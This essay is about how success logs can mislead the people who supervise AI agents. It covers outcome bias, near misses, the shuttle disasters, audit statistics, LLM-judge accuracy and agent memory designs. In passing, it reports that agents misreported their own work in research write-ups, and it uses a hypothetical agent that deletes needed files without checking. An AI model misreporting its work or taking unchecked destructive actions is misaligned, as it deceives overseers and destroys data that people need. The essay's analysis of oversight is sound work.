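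A restart can also make things worse. A cache stores answers to frequent requests, and if a restart empties it, the server has to get every answer from a database that may already be overloaded. Brooker (2021) notes that Bronson and colleagues list caching among the causes of metastable failures. Restarts accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made to the systems in *SREGym*.

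Clark and colleagues created a retry storm by setting a 50-millisecond time limit with 30 retries, sending 3,000 requests a second and briefly straining the processor. In their metastable problems, agents usually found the fault in the application, but none also identified the resource limit that combined with it to cause the collapse.

The root-cause field of an incident record can have the same gap. Brooker quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the root cause is the feedback loop, because many triggers can lead to the same failure. Suppose a record names a faulty release as the cause and its withdrawal as the fix. The loop is still there, and the next outage may start with a burst of traffic. An agent that retrieves the old record would then waste time looking for a faulty release.

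Metastable failures are rare. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), from Amazon, reports that automatic protections prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures. A log would therefore correctly show that retries nearly always help, but a supervisor can't judge retries by that success rate, because most of their harm comes in a few outages that last for hours.

### Google's experiment with more advertisements

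Companies also log successes when they test changes to their products. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. Randomisation removes the confounding that makes incident records hard to interpret, but a short test can still end before the harm appears.

Google's study of search advertising is the standard example of a metric read too early. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, warn that a change's effect during a test doesn't always predict its effect after users adapt. Showing more advertisements raises revenue at first. But the software engineer Greg Linden explains in *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) that the extra ones are of lower quality, so over time people look at and click on advertisements less and are less likely to come back. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and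 modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this learned avoidance "ads blindness" and the opposite, which users can also learn, "sightedness".

An ordinary test mixes the immediate effect of showing more advertisements with the effect of what users learn from seeing them. To separate the two, an experimenter can show two groups different numbers of advertisements for several months, then show both groups the same ones. If the group that used to see more advertisements still clicks less than the other, its users have learned to ignore them.

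The learned effect can outweigh the immediate one. If a change immediately raises revenue by 5% but users gradually learn to click 8% less, revenue ends up 3.4% lower than before the change (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966). Google found that it could earn more in the long run by showing fewer ads, and Linden reports that Google halved them on mobile devices. A short test would have recorded that cut as a failure, so people who read a metric too early can reject good changes as well as approve bad ones.

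Other companies have run long experiments too. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) studied how LinkedIn members' behaviour changes over time with different advertisements in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, describes Facebook's holdout group, a set of users who receive none of the changes under test. This group lets the company measure the combined effect of many experiments, including harms too small to notice in any single one.

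### Predicting the long run from several early measures

Few companies want to wait a year for every decision. Many use a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the long-run outcome. An analyst first works out from past data

index(s, x) = average long-run outcome for people with early measures s and characteristics x.

The early measures might be how often someone used the product in the first two weeks and how much they spent. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in a new experiment:

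estimated long-run effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives the two main assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is the Prentice criterion applied to all the early measures together. The second, comparability, means that the early measures predict the long-run outcome in the new experiment as well as they did in the past data.

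The disk example shows what happens when each assumption fails. The first two indexes below come from a past log that contains each action equally often, with every loss known.

| Worth per use (invented figures) | Delete old files | Enlarge the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Index based on whether the alert cleared | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Index that also includes whether files were deleted | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Index based on the alert, from a past log with no deletions | 0.98 | 0.90 |
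| True worth | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The first index ranks deletion higher, even though the analyst knew about every past loss, because the state of the alert doesn't capture the harm. This is the surrogate paradox. Adding one relevant measure corrects the ranking completely. The third index fails because a cleared alert was always a good result in the past but no longer is once the agent starts deleting files.

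Analysts can't test the surrogacy assumption directly, so *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) treats the choice of early measures as the critical decision. It also found that simple linear models generally predicted long-run effects better than more flexible ones, whose estimates varied too much.

Some companies use an even simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an "autosurrogate", in which the analyst estimates a metric's long-run effect from its short-run effect, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. If the factor is positive, a short-run gain always leads to a prediction of a long-run gain, so an analyst using this method at Google would have recommended showing more advertisements.

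The best evidence on how well the full method works comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared launch decisions based on the index with decisions based on two-month results. Of the changes that would have launched based on the index, 79% would also have launched on the two-month results (its precision). The index identified 65% of all the changes that would have launched on those results (its recall). For every 100 such changes, a team using the index would therefore launch 65, miss 35 and launch about 17 others that the two-month results didn't support.

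The study argues that this is good enough, because faster tests let a company try more ideas. That argument is reasonable if a mistaken launch does little damage and the company can undo it, but it is weaker for actions such as deletion, where one bad result can outweigh ten good ones.

Two-month results can also miss later effects, such as half of the losses in the disk example.

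## How people judge near misses and lucky results

A supervisor who reads an outcome log is likely to judge each decision by how it turned out, so a success label can make a careless action look careful. Psychologists have studied this habit since at least the 1980s. Inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles describe a similar habit among engineers and managers who came to accept damage because earlier flights had returned safely.

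### The same decision with a different result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, chest pain keeps a 55-year-old man from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the account, and the man dies in the other. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

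The ratings averaged 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although they should have matched because the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Baron and Hershey call this effect outcome bias. People rate a decision differently depending on its result, even when they already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

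The students may have suspected that the physician knew something more. To rule this out, another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated, on a scale from −30 to 30, a man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. His average rating was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

In another experiment, a good result made people prefer the worse decision-maker. A student drew cards from two decks, and red won. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The student drew first from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red one. If every mix is equally likely, a red card from the unknown deck raises the chance of drawing another from it to about two in three, so switching is a mistake after a win but sensible after a loss. When the student won both draws, 13 of 29 classmates became more willing to let the student choose for them,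 and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In the best replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, as a reader of a log usually does.

| Average rating of the decision to operate | Success | Failure |
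|---|---|---|
| 1988, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 1988, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap in 2023 was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, up from 0.53 and 0.21 in 1988. The change in design may explain much of the increase, because the students in 1988 saw both versions and many repeated their first rating.

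People also show the bias when they reject it in principle. In 1988, seven of the eight students asked said results shouldn't count, but still gave higher ratings after successes. In 2023, 44 people said the same, but their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the other participants thought results *should* count, so rating successes higher didn't contradict their own standards. A company that wants its reviewers to ignore results would first have to persuade them that this is right.

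Neither experiment included a group that learned no result, so the two experiments don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. In related work, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this in its main planned test.

### Near misses that count as successes

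A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. If the agent in the invented disk example never checks whether anyone needs the old files, the 95% of deletions that do no harm are near misses, and the log records nearly all of them as successes.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, but rated the manager whose mission failed quite differently.

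In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. This can be reasonable, because surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small. But Dillon and Tinsley found that these people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something goes wrong in general.

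Pilots judge close calls in a similar way. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of pilots who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. Some flights were uneventful, some ran into poor visibility and turned back safely, and some crashed. Participants rated the pilots who turned back much like those whose flights were uneventful, but rated those who crashed as worse decision-makers who had taken more risk. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline crews might judge differently.

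Sandman notes in *Interpreting near misses* that every nurse has seen breaches of infection control that infected nobody. Many conclude that the rules are forgiving, a belief that becomes dangerous when a disease like Ebola arrives.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of expertise.

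In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient", because the escape makes the system seem robust, and the second "vulnerable". When trees happen to shield a house from a mudslide, people can interpret the escape either way. Dillon thinks the interpretation mainly changes how people feel about the consequences, not how likely they think the event is. If so, giving people more accurate probabilities may not change what they do.

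The wording of a log entry might therefore affect how an engineer responds to it. "Alert cleared, no complaints" makes a deletion look like a resilient near miss, while "Deleted 4,000 files without checking whether anyone needed them; none missed so far" makes the same deletion look like a vulnerable one. The experiments didn't involve logs, but changing the wording would be easy to try.

Escaping harm doesn't always make people complacent, though. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina. Many had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but it struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on people's decisions.

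### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping at the joints. The rings were not designed to sustain any damage, but on several early flights gas eroded them or leaked past them. On January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint in one of Challenger's boosters failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

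The presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had come to treat the faulty booster joint as an acceptable risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring in the joint to a third of the depth at which tests suggested it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Earlier safe flights could not show that the next one would be safe, because nobody understood what controlled the damage.

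On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold made the joints more dangerous. The commission also found that the participants in that discussion had compared only the flights with ring damage, which had occurred at both low and high temperatures. When the commission added the flights without damage, it counted damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

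All 24 of those flights had returned safely, so a log of mission results would have shown no difference between warm and cold launches. The warning was in the inspection records, and people could see it only if they looked at the flights without damage as well as those with it. A company that investigates only its agent's failures could miss a pattern in the same way.

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia after a different kind of damage had become routine. Foam insulation from the fuel tank struck the left wing during the launch on January 16, 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that tanks had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images, even though the original requirements ruled out such debris. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to see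 the damage as something to repair between flights.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another shuttle, Atlantis. NASA treated this near miss as a problem that could wait and launched two more missions, the second of them Columbia's, before it had finished dealing with the strike.

### The normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. A group sees a departure from its standards, analyses it and finds a reason to accept it. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. The group then compares later damage with what it has already accepted instead of with the original standard, so it can accept slightly worse damage each time.

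In Vaughan's account, most of the people involved followed NASA's rules and believed they were acting responsibly. The warnings looked weaker at the time than they did later, because damage appeared on some flights and not on others. Schedule pressure mattered mainly because it shaped what everyone regarded as normal. Information also got lost on its way up the organisation.

The disk agent's rules could drift like this. At first, the agent is allowed to delete only files older than a year. When nobody complains, an engineer lowers the limit to six months, then to three. Each change is small compared with the previous limit, and each follows a long run of logged successes. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the drift if they compared the current limit with the original one and asked what evidence supported the whole change.

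The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch had substituted culture for power. The events of the evening before the launch support his objection. Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch in such cold as normal, and they recommended waiting. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The Rogers commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer.

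Perrow's criticism is persuasive about that evening, but Vaughan better explains why NASA kept flying the joints for years before it. The two accounts imply different remedies. A fixed standard helps against gradual drift, but it does little if a manager can overrule whoever points to it. The Columbia board drew heavily on Vaughan's ideas, but this is weak independent support because Vaughan worked on its report.

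The inquiries may also suffer from outcome bias, since investigators knew how each decision had ended. As Baron and Hershey point out, people don't usually set up commissions to examine policies that turned out well. NASA probably accepted many other anomalies that never caused an accident, so the two losses can't show how often accepting an anomaly leads to disaster.

### When a result is fair evidence about a decision

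Baron and Hershey gave participants all the decision-maker's information so that the result would be useless for judging the decision. A supervisor often has much less information. It is then rational to use the result as a clue to what the decision-maker knew or did.

Suppose the disk agent checks with the files' owners before half of its deletions, but the log doesn't show which half. With a check, 1% of deletions destroy needed records, and without one, 9% do, so the average is still 5%. If a deletion destroyed records, there is a 90% chance that the agent skipped the check, so a supervisor who thinks worse of the agent after such a loss is reasoning correctly. A deletion with no loss barely changes the odds that the agent skipped the check.

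If the log shows whether the agent checked before deleting something, the result adds no information about that. Deleting without checking was equally careless whether or not it did any harm. Supervisors of AI agents often have the full trajectory, so they can judge many decisions from the steps the agent took.

Baron and Hershey note that judging by results is especially useful when people have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Agents sometimes misreport their own work, as they did in write-ups of research experiments, so an independently measured result can be better evidence than a well-argued report.

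A supervisor can also learn from results how risky an action is. People learn nothing new about an ordinary deck by drawing one card, but they can learn what is in an unknown deck by drawing repeatedly. Similarly, after an agent destroys a record, the supervisor may have reason to lower the estimated value of deleting files and change the policy on deletions, even if the agent's choice was sensible given what anyone knew at the time.

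It may make sense to punish people more when they cause greater harm, even if they knew no more than others who were lucky. Severe harm can be a sign of negligence, and Baron and Hershey suggest that a simple rule might set a clearer precedent. But this is an argument about deterrence, and it doesn't make an unlucky decision worse than an identical lucky one. A log that an agent learns from should keep the question of how much to punish separate from the question of how good the decision was.

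Reviewers could also judge an agent's steps before they see the success label. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave their ratings. Hiding the label would keep reviewers from excusing a skipped check because the alert cleared, though it would not reveal a danger that nobody knows about.

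## How much weight a logged success deserves

A supervisor can calculate the chance that a logged success hides a harm from three numbers:

- h, the chance that the action does harm, before anyone looks at the label
- u, the chance of a success label if it did harm
- v, the chance of a success label if it did no harm

By Bayes' rule,

chance of harm given a success = hu / [hu + (1 − h)v].

In the invented disk example, h is 5% for deleting old files. A deletion has a 98% chance of clearing the alert in time whether or not it destroys records, so u and v are both 0.98. They cancel out, and the chance that a logged success was harmful is still 5%.

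The same rule, written in terms of odds, covers repeated successes, each of which multiplies the odds of harm by u/v. If u equals v, the odds don't change, however many successes are logged. Suppose, in that case, that a supervisor thinks deletion is equally likely to never do harm or to do harm in 5% of cases. After 1,000 logged successes, the two possibilities are still equally likely. But if the supervisor asks the files' owners about 60 deletions and finds no loss, the chance that deletion has a 5% harm rate falls to about 4%, because that rate would produce 60 harmless deletions in a row only 4.6% of the time.

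A logged success can even be slight evidence of harm. One example is a log of 1,000 deletions and 1,000 disk enlargements that doesn't record which fix the agent used. Of its 1,880 successes, 49 (2.6%) involved an unrecorded loss, compared with 1 (0.8%) of its 120 failures.

A success label deserves more weight when harm makes the label less likely. If the company compares deleted files with a list of records it must keep, and withholds the label when it finds a match, u falls. If the list catches 80% of losses, u is about 0.2 and the chance of harm after a logged success is about 1%.

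Some labels in real use are close to worthless by this measure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model judges with people who had chosen between two chatbots' answers. When the chatbots were Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, the judge GPT-5.2 chose Claude's answer in 64% of the cases where people had chosen it, and in 50% of the cases where they hadn't. If people choose each chatbot equally often, a GPT-5.2 verdict for Claude raises the chance that a person also chose Claude from 50% to only 56%. The 64% and 50% rates come from about 50 comparisons, so they are rough.

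A judge's u and v can also differ between tasks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Longer runs may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not be the cause. Either way, a company can't assume that a judge's measured accuracy on short tasks will hold on long ones.

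### Entries that age without a complaint

An old success with no complaint is safer than a new one. Let s be the share of all harms that people have reported by the time an entry reaches a certain age. Then

chance of a hidden harm = h(1 − s) / (1 − hs).

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 deletions, 50 cause losses, and the median delay before someone reports a loss is 60 days. By day 60, people have reported 25 of the losses, so 25 of the 975 entries with no reported harm (2.6%) actually caused a loss. By day 180, about 6 of the 956 entries with no reported harm (0.7%) did.

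This assumes that somebody eventually notices every loss. If people only ever notice 40% of them, 30 of the 50 stay hidden for good. Those 30 remain among the 980 entries without a complaint, so the chance that such an entry hides a loss never falls below about 3.1%.

| Age of an entry with no reported harm (invented figures) | Chance of hidden harm if people notice every loss | If they notice only 40% |
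|---|---|---|
| New | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 30 days | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 60 days | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 180 days | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The second column shows that holding entries is a poor substitute for checking them. A company that held every entry for a year would remove most of the risk in one case but less than half in the other, and it couldn't tell from the log which case it was in.

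Other fields are just as careful about what they infer from an absence of reports. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody has reported a burglary, which is fairly good evidence of a low burglary rate if 99% of residents answered the question about burglaries, but poor evidence if 10% did. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking any claim that a treatment caused no harm by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Drug regulators advise companies not to use voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

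To estimate the share of losses that people notice, the disk company could ask owners about 400 deletions more than a year old. If it finds 20 losses and had received complaints about 8 of them, people notice about 40%. The same survey would also give the company h, which it can't get from unaudited successes, however many it has.

### Choosing which entries to audit

Auditing only the logged failures would miss most false successes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents' trajectories for faults in benchmark tasks. On most benchmarks, a noticeable share of the most serious findings came from tasks the agent had passed.

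Auditors should choose entries at random, but they needn't give every entry the same chance. They can check more of the entries where a harm would be severe or irreversible, as long as they record each entry's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. Each harm they find then counts as

1 / (chance that the auditors would select that entry).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 deletions were on finance servers and 900 were on other machines. Auditors check half of the first group and a tenth of the second. They find 10 losses among the 50 finance deletions and 3 among the other 90. The raw rate is 13 in 140, or 9.3%, which is too high because finance servers are overrepresented in the sample. After reweighting, the 10 losses count as 20 and the 3 count as 30, so the estimate is 50 losses in 1,000 deletions, or 5%.

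The weights also show why checking too few entries from a group is risky. Each loss found on the other machines adds a full percentage point to the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer by chance changes it noticeably. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum chance of selection. Above that minimum, they make the chance proportional to √[m(1 − m)], where m is the expected share of good results among similar entries. This concentrates the audit on entries whose result is uncertain. In the disk example, it would mean checking finance deletions about 2.2 times as often as the others. If losing a finance record is also ten times as bad as losing another record, and the company wants to estimate total damage, the ratio becomes 22.

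In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues compared random audits with the usual shortcut, which measures a judge's average error rates once and uses them to correct every agent's score. The shortcut was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The audits had an average error of about 2 points and almost no systematic error. In another simulation, uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation. A supervisor who only wants to know the rate of harm can therefore sample entries uniformly. Sampling some entries more heavily is more useful for finding severe cases.

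These simulations were partly based on invented data, and the researchers haven't yet run the method on real agents with live judges. The method also relies on auditors giving correct answers.

Auditors can mislead themselves by checking the estimate after every entry and stopping when it looks good enough. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes each and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each episode. The interval contained the true value after every episode in only 53.5% of the audits. A wider interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%. But its guarantee assumes independent tasks and a single agent that doesn't change, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps adding to its memory.

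### A few careful labels and many cheap ones

Asking owners about deleted files takes days, whereas a language model can read a list of the files and flag likely losses in seconds. Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of careful labels with a large number of cheap ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. For a rate of harm, the estimate is

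harm rate in the audited entries + λ × (share flagged in the rest of the log − share flagged in the audited entries).

The number λ sets how much the model's labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate has no systematic error for any fixed λ, even if those labels are biased. In the disk example, a model that flags too many files does this in both parts of the log, and the excess cancels out.

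Suppose the company has 10,000 deletions and asks owners about 400 of them, chosen at random. The owners report losses in 4.5% of those 400. The model flags 7% of the 400 and 8% of the other 9,600, so the audited sample probably contains slightly too few risky deletions. The estimated loss rate rises to 5.5% with λ at 1, or to 4.8% with λ at 0.34.

Suppose the model catches 60% of losses and wrongly flags about 5% of harmless deletions, so that false alarms are as common as losses. An audit of 400 deletions alone has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Setting λ to 1 raises this to 1.3, so adding the model's labels makes the estimate worse. The best λ, about 0.34, lowers it to 1.0, which is equivalent to auditing about 490 deletions. When harms are rare, even a fairly good model saves only a modest amount of auditing.

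Chen and colleagues tested the method on the chatbot comparisons, using people's choices for a random 10% of the data. With a well-chosen λ, 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 points with λ at 1. Correcting for the judge's estimated error rates gave intervals of 76 to 96 points, too wide to be useful. For some pairs of chatbots, the intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true figure. This is good evidence for the method on ordinary quality judgments, where both answers are common, but weaker evidence for rare harms. The study used no agent logs.

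### What a clean audit rules out

An audit that finds no harm still puts an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the true rate of harm. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If an audit of 300 cases finds no harm, a supervisor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

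Higher confidence requires more cases. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies the same calculation to an event other than harm in audits of AI research agents. At 99% confidence, showing that the event's rate is below 5% requires 90 episodes without the event, and showing that it is below 1% requires 459.

The 300 cases count in full only if the auditors would have found any harm in them. If the auditors only check for complaints about deletions that are 60 days old, half of the losses haven't surfaced, so 300 clean cases count as 150 and the limit rises to 2%. If people also notice only 40% of losses, the cases count as 60 and the limit is 5%, which is no better than what the company would see with the true rate.

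Nor do 300 entries count as 300 if the agent copied them from one another. Suppose the agent's memory contained ten original deletions and the agent repeated each one on 30 nearly identical machines. If the files on those machines are equally needed or unneeded, the audit has really examined ten cases. With ten clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 26%. For partial similarity, statisticians use

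effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of entries in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even with a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 entries count as about 77, and the limit is roughly 4%.

Ameur and colleagues show that treating related results as independent can easily mislead. They simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between systems in 18.8% of trials, compared with 3.5% for an analysis that accounted for which tasks shared a repository.

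To make this correction, a company has to know which entries came from which others, and software can lose that information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory tool that merged similar lessons and counted how many runs each lesson came from. An early version lost the count when it merged lessons. Another fault counted a lesson twice if the language model listed it twice.

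Some statisticians object to using the rule of three for decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits compounds the rule's pessimism. If a repair has ten steps, each with 300 clean audits, the combined limit is nearly 10%, although all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their maximum. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from what people already know about the risk and using the whole range of plausible rates. That is sensible when the prior knowledge is good. But the rule of three is a useful safeguard when a supervisor has seen thousands of cleared alerts and no complaints, and so may feel well informed about deletion while knowing nothing about its harms.

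### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

The rule also shows how much auditing a decision needs. Deletion leads enlargement by 8 percentage points in the invented log. If one loss is as bad as ten successes are good, deletion is the better action only if it does harm in less than 0.08 / 10 = 0.8% of cases. The company would need 3 / 0.008 = 375 clean audits to establish that. In general,

clean audits needed = 3 × (weight of the harm) / (lead in logged success rate).

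If a loss counts as much as 100 successes, the company needs 3,750 clean audits. If it counts as much as 1,000, the company needs 37,500. At that point, making the action reversible or requiring approval for it would be cheaper than proving it safe. Audits usually reveal a bad action much earlier. If an action causes harm 5% of the time, the first 60 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one loss.

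### Holding fresh entries back

A log can also mark new successes as provisional, so that agents don't learn from them until someone has checked them or enough time has passed.

Waiting delays the benefit if the new action is good. Suppose a new fix clears 98% of alerts, the existing one clears 90%, and the agent handles 20 alerts a day. While the company follows up a first batch for 60 days, the agent uses the existing fix on 1,200 alerts. Waiting loses 0.08 × 1,200 = 96 successes if the new fix is harmless, but avoids a loss equivalent to 0.42 × 1,200 = 504 successes if it is as dangerous as deletion. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the fix is that dangerous is above 96 / (96 + 504) = 16%. If a destroyed record cancels out 100 successes instead of ten, the threshold falls to 1.6%.

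In *MemGuard*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a memory whose entries start as provisional. A language model grades each run on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions worked and whether the lesson applies elsewhere. An entry becomes active only if both its score and the confidence in that score are high enough. Both values stay attached to the entry and affect how often the agent retrieves it and which entry prevails when entries conflict.

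MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of tasks. Keeping the grades worked better than using them once as a filter and then discarding them. With Qwen-3.5-Plus on one set of web tasks, the success rate was 44.2% without memory, 52.0% with the filter and 58.4% with MemGuard. In an audit of 60 wrongly accepted runs, MemGuard kept 38 from becoming active.

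The other 22 got through, and the study measured success at the task, not harm. MemGuard also holds entries back because their grades are in doubt, not because they are recent. The disk agent's deletions would score well on the visible evidence, so they would become active immediately. The experiments did not test a waiting period based on how long harms take to surface.

Entries can go out of date during a long wait. *Experience Rot* (2026) had agents complete a task and then a later one after the software had changed. With their own outdated experience, they succeeded in 46% of cases. When researchers wrote the earlier experience and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied the check and succeeded in 88%. Much of the research on agent memory uses histories written by researchers, so it may understate the damage that old records do. For the disk company, a reasonable compromise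 is to hold back the recommendation to delete files but make other facts from the run, such as the machine's new disk size, available immediately.

### Recording usefulness and harm separately

A single success label can't distinguish an action that people have checked and found harmless from one that nobody has checked. A log entry could have one field for whether the action worked and another for harm, with the values "found", "looked for and not found" and "not checked". The entry would also need the date and method of the last check. An agent could then take the actions whose harm rate is below a set limit and rank them by usefulness, and the supervisor could calculate that limit from the checked entries.

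Short summaries easily lose the second field. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) builds a test around this problem. An agent inherits six one-line memories and may look up the full records behind two of them. One memory is about a discount that, according to its full record, lost customers and must not be used again. In one version of the test, the one-line memory includes only the discount's good result. An agent that looks up the records with the most worrying summaries would have no reason to pick this one.

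Separate fields for success and harm are easy to add, and they would have prevented the disk agent from treating 980 cleared alerts as 980 safe deletions. It is unclear whether agents would act on the harm field. MemGuard has no such field, and in the experiments with TAME, written notes about risks had little effect.

### Correcting lessons along with labels

When someone discovers that a record was wrongly deleted, the company should change the log so that it no longer labels the deletion a success. By then, the agent may have imitated the deletion and written rules based on it. If someone deletes one of those rules but keeps the runs it was based on, the agent can write it again.

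*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which entries the agent used to produce each summary, stored answer or procedure. When someone corrects or deletes an entry, the system withdraws everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, and returns an item to use only after it passes checks. In tests, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available after a correction, a deletion or a change to a tool, while MemoRepair left none available when its record of which entries produced each item was complete.

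That zero follows from the design, so it isn't much of a finding. The results on the system's drawbacks are more informative. Only 5% to 45% of the items that were candidates for rebuilding returned to use, depending on the tasks and the type of change. One missing link can also hide a whole chain of later lessons. When the researchers removed just 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 62% did.

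*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that were correct when an agent recorded them but later became invalid. For example, an agent remembers that a software library passed verification, but someone later revokes the security key the library depends on, and the announcement names only the key. Agents based on GPT-6 Luna with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items whose problem lay in a dependency.

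The researchers' system, Tether, stores each verdict with the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, Tether searches the whole memory and marks the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. This reduced the 62% to 0.3%, and the agents ran 37% fewer checks than if they had verified everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

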